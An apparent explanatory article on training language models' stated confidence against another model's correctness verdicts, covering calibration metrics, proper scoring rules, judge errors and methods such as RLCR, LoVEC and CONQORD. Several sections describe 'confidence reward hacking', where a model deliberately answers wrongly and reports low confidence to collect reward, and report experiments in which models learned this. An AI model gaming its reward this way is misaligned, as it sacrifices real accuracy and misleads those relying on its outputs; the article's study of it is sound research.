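# Training a model's confidence on another model's verdicts: whose uncertainty is learned

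## What does it mean to train a model's confidence, and why is a judge needed?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a confidence to an answer, such as "80% sure". This number is the probability that the answer is correct. A model can state it in words, and researchers can also estimate it from the model's internal activity. Models tend to give numbers that are much too high, so developers train them to give better ones, using answers already marked right or wrong. Another language model often marks the free-text answers, and the training treats its verdicts as the truth.

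*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons in text before it answers, was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow, but the model settled on York, remarked that it was not 100% sure, and gave a confidence of 85.

This mistake alone is not evidence that 85% was a bad estimate. A model that says it is 85% confident should be wrong about three times in twenty, and York may be one of the three. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), about 80% of all the cases given a probability of 80% should turn out positive. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability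 that a given answer is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. The 85% describes that uncertainty.

### Ten answers and three sets of numbers

Suppose three models give the same ten answers, five of them correct, and differ only in the confidence they state. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
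| 1 | yes | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | yes | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | no | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | no | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | no | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **ECE** | | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.345 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

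Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. When Model A gives 90% confidence, it is right four times in five, a gap of 0.10. When it gives 80%, it is right one time in five, a gap of 0.60. Its ECE is the average of these gaps, 0.35. Model B has no gap in any group, so its ECE is 0.

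AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Of the 25 such pairs in the table, Model A puts 16 in the right order, ties on 8 and gets one backwards, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Model B orders the answers the same way, so its AUROC is also 0.80. Model A ranks its answers well but is badly calibrated, since anyone who relies on its "80% sure" will be wrong most of the time.

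Model C has the opposite fault. It gives 50% confidence every time and half its answers are correct, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn about this weakness of ECE and add that its value depends on how one draws the groups. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), penalises both faults. Lower scores are better, and Model B has the lowest.

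Real models behave like Model A. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.178 for the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated. They then fitted a correction that shifts the numbers without reordering them, which lowered ECE to 0.013 and left AUROC at 0.825. On three other question sets, however, the same correction left an average ECE of 0.274. Damani and colleagues compared methods and found that the best one for ranking was not the best calibrated. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer ranked best, with an AUROC of 0.72, but had an ECE of 0.36. A model that they had trained to state its confidence ranked slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.69, but had an ECE of 0.03.

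Training can therefore help a lot, and it can do so with little data. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods they tried. But someone or something has to grade those answers. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score are each calculated from a confidence and a verdict for every answer, and they depend on the truth only through the verdict.

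### Why the true probability is the best report

Training needs a penalty that a model cannot reduce by exaggerating or by hedging. Let *p* be the true probability that an answer is correct and *q* the confidence that the model reports. Under the Brier score the model pays (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. On average it pays

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

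The last term does not depend on the report, and the other term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model minimizes its average penalty by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. With *p* at 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.20 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, it would average 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, so training would push the model towards certainty.

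A model rewarded only for calibration could write an answer that is sure to be wrong, report 0% confidence, and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues prevent this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model accurately reports its chance *p* of being correct, its average reward is *p*², so an answer more likely to be correct always earns more, and deliberate failure earns nothing. They prove that the result extends to other bounded proper scoring rules, but it fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an accurate confidence report earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for failing on purpose.

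In practice, the outcome in the formula is whatever the checker returns, though the discussion so far has assumed it is the truth. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a closely related reward, which is highest when the model's confidence equals the expected value of a validity verdict on the answer. The confidence is therefore the probability that a particular checker will judge the answer valid.

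### Who decides what is correct

Sometimes a simple program can check whether an answer is correct. Damani and colleagues used string matching on HotpotQA and a rule-based checker for mathematics. String matching works when there is a single correct response, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, and rules can often establish that two formulas are equal. But in ordinary language, the same point can be phrased in too many ways for anyone to list.

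Exact matching can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer, the answer known to be correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a forecasting question where the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". *PoTRE* (2026) records exact matching rejecting 7/5 where the reference is 1.4, and "Option I" where it is "I". Looser matching can accept wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a question about moving quickly on foot, where the response "A bank run" is wrong but contains the reference, "run". A long-winded model can also name several candidates and get credit for the one that matches.

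Training therefore uses a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or scores its quality. Kapoor and colleagues compared judges with substring matching on questions from five exam subjects, using human grading as the standard. Substring matching's estimate of the answering model's accuracy differed from the human figure by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 for GPT-4. The judges did worse in some subjects. GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate than substring matching in anatomy and mathematics. These gaps are also in overall accuracy, where wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel out. Such errors don't automatically cancel when a confidence is trained on individual verdicts.

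Chandak and colleagues compared verdicts answer by answer and found that a judge agrees much better with the ground truth when it sees the reference answer. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A model hundreds of times smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with the reference. The reference helps because the judge then has to recognise that two expressions mean the same thing, rather than know the answer itself. But for some tasks, such as producing any graph that contains a cycle, checking the answer directly is easier than comparing it with one particular solution.

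In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,500 expert-written questions with reference answers. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answer with the reference, allowing for equivalent formats. *OpenResearcher* (2026) prints a judge prompt of this type in full. It tells the judge to extract the final answer, compare it with the reference without trying to solve the problem, and return yes or no, choosing no if there is any ambiguity. The judge also extracts the stated confidence, entering 100 if the response contains none. The judge's instructions affect which answers count as correct. The judge in *PoTRE* accepted "Aspergillosis", which is a fungal infection, where the reference was "Fungal infection", but a judge under stricter instructions might well reject it.

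Many of the questions people ask have no reference answer. A judge can still give its opinion without one. Another substitute is a reward model, which gives each response a single score. Developers train it on preferences, typically people's choices between two responses, and a higher score means a better response by the standard of those preferences. The score need not be a probability, and a response that scores 3 is not three times as likely to be correct as one that scores 1. Developers therefore have to convert the scores before using them to train a model's confidence.

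### What the confidence might be tracking

The judge's verdict on the model's answer can differ from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives every response two labels, one from the judge and one from an "oracle" such as a human expert. The judge's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. Because of these errors, the share of answers that a judge passes is in general a biased estimate of accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out. The errors also make calibration results ambiguous. Hanada and Futami note that if more answers pass than the confidences predicted, the confidences may be too low or the annotator may accept answers too readily.

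In the York example, Qwen3-14B gives the answer, the larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct judges it, and the correct answer is Glasgow. Xi and colleagues checked 700 of the judge's gradings by hand. What does a model's confidence measure after training on verdicts like these?

Trained confidence is meant to reflect what the model itself knows. Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before the answer, and it gave York 66% where the model had said 85%. The probe was mostly good at telling which questions the model knows. Given one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the right one higher only 65% of the time. It also missed firm misconceptions, still averaging 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*,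 found something similar in ten models. Trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but further away it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that even before any such training, several models' stated confidence depended more on how famous the subject was than on whether they knew the fact.

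A confidence could also track how hard the question is for anybody. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define difficulty as the share of a population of models that gets a question wrong. The more a model's answers changed when the researchers reworded a mathematics problem, the more other models failed on it (correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 on two problem sets). This held even among problems the model itself had solved. Kapoor and colleagues compare judging from the question alone to predicting the mistakes of a friend who dabbles in many languages. With a record of her errors in each language, one only has to recognise which language she is speaking. To test how well this works, they replaced the answers in their training data with incorrect ones and kept the original verdicts, so that only the questions carried information. The resulting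 confidence was surprisingly good, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers.

Researchers disagree about how much a model knows about its own correctness beyond how difficult a question is. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen and Llama models predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own, which suggests they have little private self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) counters that models often succeed and fail on the same questions, and that this overlap can hide any private knowledge they have. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only attempts at equally difficult questions. An estimate based on a model's own past record still ranked those attempts better than chance, though its AUROC lead over the model's stated confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05.

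The last possibility is that the confidence might reflect how readily the judge accepts answers. The judge's verdicts are the only information about correctness that the model gets in training, so it can score better by predicting them from anything in the question or answer that tends to go with a pass. If the judge never made mistakes, this would be the same as predicting whether the answer is correct.

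The three candidates usually give similar numbers, because when a question is easy, the model tends to know the answer and the judge tends to accept it. They differ in unusual cases. When this model happens to have learned an obscure fact that other models haven't, its confidence should be high if it tracks the model's knowledge, but low if it tracks the question's difficulty. When the model guesses at a question that most models miss, and words the guess in a way the judge usually accepts, its confidence should be low if it tracks knowledge or difficulty, but high if it tracks the judge's verdict.

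## How do confidence targets come from a judge in practice?

What a model's confidence measures depends first on the confidence target, the number that training moves the confidence towards. A judge can supply this number as a yes/no verdict, a quality rating, a reward-model score or a probability. These mean different things, so even a model that learned perfectly could report a different confidence in the same answer under each.

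### Yes/no verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues used models that are now old, but their procedure is still typical. An answering model (LLaMA-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, or Mistral 7B) answers a question. For open-ended questions, the researchers then give GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it replies yes or no to whether the two answers are equivalent. They instruct it to overlook small differences in format and to fail a response that offers two different answers. They built about 20,000 graded examples this way from 16 existing question sets.

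The researchers then trained the model on these examples. Each example has a question, an answer, and a further question about whether the answer is correct, with "no" and "yes" as the options. Training adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model gives more probability to the option that matches the grader's verdict. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". This training can also disturb the model's other predictions, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The average ECE was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.299 without it. Finally, they used 2,000 held-back examples to fit the temperature, a single number that stretches or shrinks all the confidences together. Those examples came from the same graded collection, so this last step also fits the confidence to the grader's verdicts.

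The judge labels each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Over many similar answers, the logarithmic penalty used in this kind of training is lowest when the model's confidence equals the share the judge marked correct. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is the judge and marks 70 of 100 such answers correct, training pushes the model's confidence toward 70%, even if 60 or 80 of them were actually correct.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-3.5 Turbo and human graders as high, but their figures compare only how many answers each grader passed in total. The gap between those totals averaged 8.7 points, ranging from 2.3 in philosophy to 14.8 in anatomy and in mathematics. If one grader passes 15 more answers in a hundred than another, the two must disagree about at least 15 answers, and possibly many more. The human graders were some of the paper's authors, and all the answers came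 from one model, LLaMA-2 13B. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the more accurate GPT-4 to save time and money.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) still takes its labels from verdicts of this kind, in which a judge compares free-text forecasts with what later happened. The study collected three forecasts on each of 3,945 questions for two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Probes were then trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the forecast would match the outcome, while the forecasting models stayed unchanged. The judge's job is fairly easy because it has the known outcome as a reference answer.

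A yes/no verdict can also shape a model's confidence without the model stating a number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each open-ended question, then rewards agreement in meaning among correct answers and discourages it among wrong ones. After training, the amount of agreement between samples serves as the confidence. On four question sets, average ECE fell by up to 57%. The method depends on knowing which answers are correct. If a judge passed a wrong answer, the training would reward the model for repeating it, and the repetition would count as high confidence.

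### The same target without a judge

Several well-known methods train confidence on yes/no labels but get the labels from an answer key. One is the reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness minus the Brier penalty, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out as a formula. With *m* equal to 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* for the confidence, the reward is

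*m* − (*q* − *m*)².

Because *m* appears twice, replacing the key with a judge would change both which answers the model learns to give and the number its confidence is trained to match.

Another method, Rewarding Doubt, treats the model's confidence *c* as a bet. The reward is log *c* if the answer is right and log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, that is −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses this reward to train a model that diagnoses four abdominal diseases. An answer counts as right if it matches the diagnosis in the patient's record, which a program can check because there are so few possible answers.

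Both of these rewards apply to the one confidence that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probability that the model gives to every number it could have written. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of writing the confidence *i*%, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

This is the Brier penalty averaged over everything the model might have said. Li and colleagues prove that its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. After ConfTuner training on HotpotQA, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on that set fell from 0.480 to 0.041, and its average over five question sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Li and colleagues argue against taking targets from a model's judgment because that introduces that model's bias. LACIE, which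 they put in this category, had an average ECE of 0.239 in the same tests. But LACIE and ConfTuner differ in more than the source of their labels, so the gap between their averages doesn't show how much harm the judgment did.

A single 0 or 1 is a noisy estimate of a probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by having the model attempt each question several times. It trains confidence partly on whether the given answer is correct and partly on the share of attempts that are correct. If four of eight attempts succeed, that share is 50% for right and wrong attempts alike, so this part of the target measures how hard the question is for the model. The method also keeps the confidence reward from affecting the reasoning, because Ma and colleagues found that mixing the two, as RLCR does, lowers accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks,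 Qwen3-8B was 4.3% more accurate with their method than with RLCR, and its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such rewards. It separates the checker, which decides whether an answer is correct, from the two rewards, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, that depend on the confidence. RLCR prevents what the paper calls confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose and reports low confidence. In the paper's experiments, models trained with rewards that allow this sometimes learned to do it. The proofs assume that every question has a definite set of correct answers, and a judge that gives partial credit doesn't fit that assumption.

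### Ratings of quality

Partial credit becomes hard to avoid when a model writes whole paragraphs, since even one sentence can be partly true. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to write a paragraph about a person, place or thing and to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model reads each sentence together with evidence, in this case the top ten Google results for the subject, and rates its accuracy from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct). The reward compares the two numbers. With the rating *f* and the confidence *c* both divided by ten, a paragraph of *n* sentences earns

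λ · (1/*n*) Σ [1 + (*f*ᵢ log *c*ᵢ + (1 − *f*ᵢ) log(1 − *c*ᵢ)) / *R*ₘₐₓ],

where λ and *R*ₘₐₓ only set the scale.

If the fact-checker always gives a sentence the same rating, the reward is highest when the model's confidence *c* equals that rating. Often, though, the model can't tell apart sentences that get different ratings, so it maximises the average reward over them. If their mean rating is *f̄*, the part of this average that depends on *c* is *f̄* log *c* + (1 − *f̄*) log(1 − *c*), which is largest at *c* = *f̄*. The confidence target is therefore the fact-checker's average rating of the sentences that the model can't tell apart.

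One of the two ways Zhang and colleagues trained the models was with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes several paragraphs on the same subject, each paragraph is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO needs new ratings throughout training, and buying them from GPT-4o would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the answering model to check facts.

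The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs ratings only once. The original model writes a paragraph, and GPT-4o rates its sentences. The training pair consists of two versions of that paragraph, one with GPT-4o's ratings as its confidences and one with random numbers that differ from the ratings. Training makes the version with the ratings more likely relative to the other.

DPO does not use the reward formula, and in theory it trains the model towards a different confidence. Suppose GPT-4o rates 60% of sentences of some kind as 10 and the rest as 0. The average rating is 6, so the formula rewards a confidence of 6. In the DPO data, however, the preferred versions of these sentences never contain a 6 and most often contain a 10, so training favours 10, the most common rating.

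GRPO and DPO gave similar results. On subjects held back from training, the average squared gap between Llama's confidence and GPT-4o's rating was 0.108 before training, 0.057 after GRPO and 0.060 after DPO. DPO did slightly worse when the model's own ratings replaced GPT-4o's. On the short questions of TriviaQA, the trained models had an ECE of 0.063 (GRPO) and 0.069 (DPO), compared with 0.022 for Rewarding Doubt. That difference is weak evidence about judges versus answer keys, because Rewarding Doubt was trained on 174,000 trivia questions and these models on about 5,600 examples of a different task.

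To check GPT-4o's ratings, two people with master's degrees in computer science rated 312 sentences using the same prompt. GPT-4o's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the average of theirs, almost as high as the 0.91 between the two people. This is good evidence that GPT-4o puts sentences in roughly the right order. But Spearman correlation compares only order, so it can't detect ratings that are consistently too high or too low. A fact-checker that rated every sentence two points too high would still have a perfect correlation, as long as no rating hit the top of the scale, and the confidence trained on its ratings would be two points too high. The check also covers only GPT-4o, not the copies of the much smaller answering models that supplied the ratings for GRPO.

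#### A rating of 5 is not a 50% chance

Even perfect ratings would be flawed confidence targets, because they measure how accurate a sentence is rather than how likely it is to be correct. The fact-checking prompt defines 4 to 6 as "partially correct", a mixture of accurate and inaccurate information. The answering model's prompt defines confidence as how certain the model is that the sentence is factually correct. The reward treats the two numbers as interchangeable.

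One of the prompt's sample sentences states that the Great Fire of London happened in 1666 and destroyed nearly half of the city's modern skyscrapers. The date is right, but London had no skyscrapers then. A fact-checker could reasonably give this sentence a 4 or a 5 out of 10, even though the probability that it is true is zero. Other sentences make a single obscure claim of a kind that is true half the time. The fact-checker gives each of these either 10 or 0, and the average is 5, so a confidence of 5 does mean a 50% chance of being true. After training, the model reports about 5 in both cases, and a reader can't tell a sentence that is certainly half true from one that has an even chance of being entirely true.

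Higher ratings have the same ambiguity. The prompt assigns 7 to 9 to sentences that are generally accurate with minor issues, so a long sentence with one wrong date might get a 9. A confidence of 9 would describe well how much of the sentence is true, but it would mislead someone who needs the whole sentence to be right.

Rating single claims instead of sentences would remove most of the ambiguity, since a single claim is less likely to be half true. Zhang and colleagues considered this but preferred sentences, which are easier to read and need no extra step to split up the text. Their choice is reasonable for measuring how accurate a text is, but less suitable for obtaining a probability.

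#### What the code rewards

The code in the paper's appendix differs from the formula. It rescales the logarithmic score to a maximum of 10, then raises it to the power 1.5 to amplify good and bad results. When the rating is always the same, this doesn't change the best confidence, because raising scores to a power keeps them in the same order. When ratings vary, the model maximises the average amplified score, and the confidence that does this is no longer the average rating.

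Suppose that similar sentences get a 10 nine times out of ten and a 0 otherwise. The best confidence is 9 under the plain logarithmic score, but about 9.2 under the code's amplified version. The power gives extra weight to scores that are already high, which moves the best confidence slightly towards the more common outcome. The model can only write whole numbers, so rounding usually removes this shift. But if 74% of the ratings are 10 and the rest are 0, the plain score is highest at a confidence of 7 and the amplified one at 8. The amplified score is therefore not strictly proper, although this distortion is much smaller than the one caused by confusing partial truth with probability.

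A larger weakness is that the code would in principle allow confidence reward hacking. A sentence that is certain to get a 0, with a stated confidence of 0, earns the maximum of 31.6. A sentence with an 80% chance of a 10 and a 20% chance of a 0, with a stated confidence of 8, earns 28.3 on average, plus 1.2 from a small bonus for accuracy. The model could therefore earn more by writing deliberate falsehoods. Additional rewards, such as one for informativeness, and a penalty for drifting from the original model can counteract this. Zhang and colleagues looked for reward hacking and found none. The average accuracy rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 after GRPO training and 0.72 in the original model, and the paragraphs were almost as long as the original model's.

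They also tried replacing the logarithm with a squared or a linear penalty. A version of ECE adapted to graded ratings was 0.025 with the logarithm, 0.087 with the squared penalty and 0.108 with the linear one. They attribute the logarithm's advantage to its being a proper scoring rule. That could explain why it beat the linear penalty, but not why it beat the squared penalty, which is also proper. A more likely reason for that gap is that the logarithm penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily.

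Scores from rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge applies to an answer, are also hard to read as probabilities. Leading developers now train with such scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 learned from a judge guided by rubrics, and Kimi K3 from a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates. Neither developer, it adds, reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. Both use the scores to train the model's answers, not its stated confidence. If someone did use them as confidence targets, an essay that met seven of ten criteria would get a 7, but that score would not be a 70% probability of any particular outcome.

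### Reward-model scores

A rating at least has a scale that someone has defined in words. A reward model's score does not. The usual training takes two responses to the same question, one of which people preferred, and minimises

−log σ(*s*ₕ − *s*ₗ),

where *s*ₕ is the score of the preferred response, *s*ₗ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This probability is the chance that people prefer one response to the other. It is not the chance that either is correct. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to the scores of all responses to one question would leave the penalty unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor accordingly describe such scores as meaningful only within a single prompt.

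In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of getting a confidence from preferences. They first attached confidences to existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A preferred response with a confidence of 0.9 or a rejected one with 0.1 counted as a good match, and swapping these confidences made a bad match. They trained a reward model to favour good matches, then used its scores to train LLaMA-2 7B. Calibration improved but accuracy fell. They suspect that the model learned to write worse responses and give them low confidence, which would be confidence reward hacking.

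Their main method, CONQORD, separates the two tasks. A reward model scores only the quality of the response, and a second reward encourages confidence to follow the same order as quality. For response *i* in a batch, with confidence *c*ᵢ and score *s*ᵢ, this second reward is

Σ (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other responses *j*. A pair adds to the reward if the response with the higher score also has the higher confidence, and subtracts from it if the order is reversed. The total reward is the quality score plus 0.4 times this sum.

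The formula rewards more than the right order. Collecting everything that multiplies *c*ᵢ gives

*c*ᵢ · *N*(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) + terms without *c*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of responses in the batch and *s̄* is their average score. With the rest of the batch fixed, the reward is a straight line in the model's confidence, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. If the response scores above the batch average, the best confidence is 1. If it scores below, the best confidence is 0. Nothing in between is ever better, except that a response exactly at the average earns the same whatever the confidence. If the model is unsure how its response will score, it should still report 1 or 0, depending on whether it expects to beat the average.

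Suppose four responses in a batch score 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5, so the best confidences are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the top response had scored 9 instead of 3, the average would be 2, and the best confidence for the second response would drop from 1 to 0, even though that response and its score were the same. One extreme score can change the target for the others because the reward multiplies by the size of each gap, although Tao and colleagues describe the reward as robust to outliers. The batch also mixes responses to different questions, which the reward model was never trained to compare.

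The reward model learned from preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it does not rank answers by correctness, even within a single question. Human or reward-model preferences for other features, such as confident wording, can also raise a score.

Even so, CONQORD often improved calibration considerably. Tao and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on 500 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. In both tests, GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers. The table shows ECE for the original model, when it simply states its confidence, and for the model after training.

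| Answering model | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, trained | Natural Questions, original | Natural Questions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.459 | 0.227 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.028 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.389 | 0.292 |

After training, the largest model was the worst calibrated of the four on both question sets. On TruthfulQA its ECE was still 0.494, while a prompting method that has the model reason step by step reached 0.370 without training. Zephyr's ECE improved, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 37%.

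Despite its excellent figures, Mistral's confidence carried only a little information about whether its answers on TruthfulQA were right, with a correlation of just 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. It was right about 33% of the time, and a model that gave 33% confidence to every answer would also have an ECE near zero, like Model C in the earlier table with its constant 50%.

The reward favours confidences of 0 and 1, so a model that reached the optimum would report only certainties and would be well calibrated only if it were almost never wrong about them. The trained models could still be well calibrated because they evidently stopped short of that optimum. The penalty for drifting from the original model may have held them back, or training may have ended before the confidences reached the extremes. LLaMA-2 7B also started out badly overconfident. It was right on 24% of the TruthfulQA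 questions and had an ECE of 0.633, so lowering its confidence in some answers would almost always have brought that confidence closer to its accuracy. For example, it repeated the common myth that people must wait 24 hours before filing a missing person report, and its confidence in this answer fell from 0.9 before training to 0.0 afterwards. Such improvements are real, but their size depends on when training stops, because the reward doesn't target the right probability.

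### A judge's probability

A judge can avoid these problems of scale by giving the probability that the answer is correct. It can write the number out, or researchers can read it from the probabilities that the judge gives to "correct" and "incorrect" as its next word. If training penalises the squared gap (*q* − *r*)² between the model's confidence *q* and the judge's probability *r*, the best *q* is the average of *r* over answers that the model can't tell apart.

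The judge's probability contains information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict. If a judge considers each of a hundred similar answers 60% likely to be correct, and says yes whenever the probability is above one half, all hundred answers pass. Training on those verdicts pushes the model toward 100% confidence, while training on the probabilities pushes it toward 60%. Whether 60% is better depends on whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated.

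Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, built a judge that estimates the probability that a response's final answer is correct. They use this probability to reward correct answers, not as a target for stated confidence, but the steps for producing it would be the same. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads the problem and the response without seeing a reference answer. Because a language model's choice can depend on the order of the options, the judge answers twice, once with each order of "correct" and "incorrect", and the researchers average the two results. They then correct the probabilities with a two-parameter curve fitted to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. Other models wrote those answers, and the curve stayed fixed while the new model trained.

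Rewarding the model with the judge's probabilities worked about as well as using an answer key. The answering model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 72.2% of the problems in a standard test set before training, 76.8% after training on the judge's probabilities and 76.9% after training on the key. On answers the model wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge had the same underlying model, averaging and correction as the first, but its probabilities were read from its next-word predictions. Its ECE was 0.141.

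The judge's calibration did not hold everywhere. In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge gave these answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. A model trained to match the judge's probabilities would have learned an average confidence of 28%.

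## What does a well-trained model learn when the judge is wrong?

An ideal learner is a model that has unlimited graded examples, can represent any pattern in them, and trains until no other confidence would lower its average penalty. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the true probability of the outcome used to compute the penalty, which here is the judge's yes or no. Among answers that the ideal learner can't tell apart, its confidence is therefore the share that the judge accepts.

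Let *m* be the true probability that such an answer is correct. Let *a* be the judge's false-acceptance rate and *b* the share of correct answers that it accepts, which is one minus its false-rejection rate. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*, so the learned confidence is

*bm* + *a*(1 − *m*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*.

Hanada and Futami derive the same expression for error-prone annotators, whose labels distort calibration tests in this way. The expression equals *m* for every answer only if the judge is perfect (*a* = 0 and *b* = 1).

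### A judge with constant error rates

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the question. Of 100 answers that each have a 20% chance of being correct, about 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. The judge accepts about 18 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, 42 in all, so the ideal learner assigns each one a confidence of 42%.

| True probability | Learned confidence | Difference |
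|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

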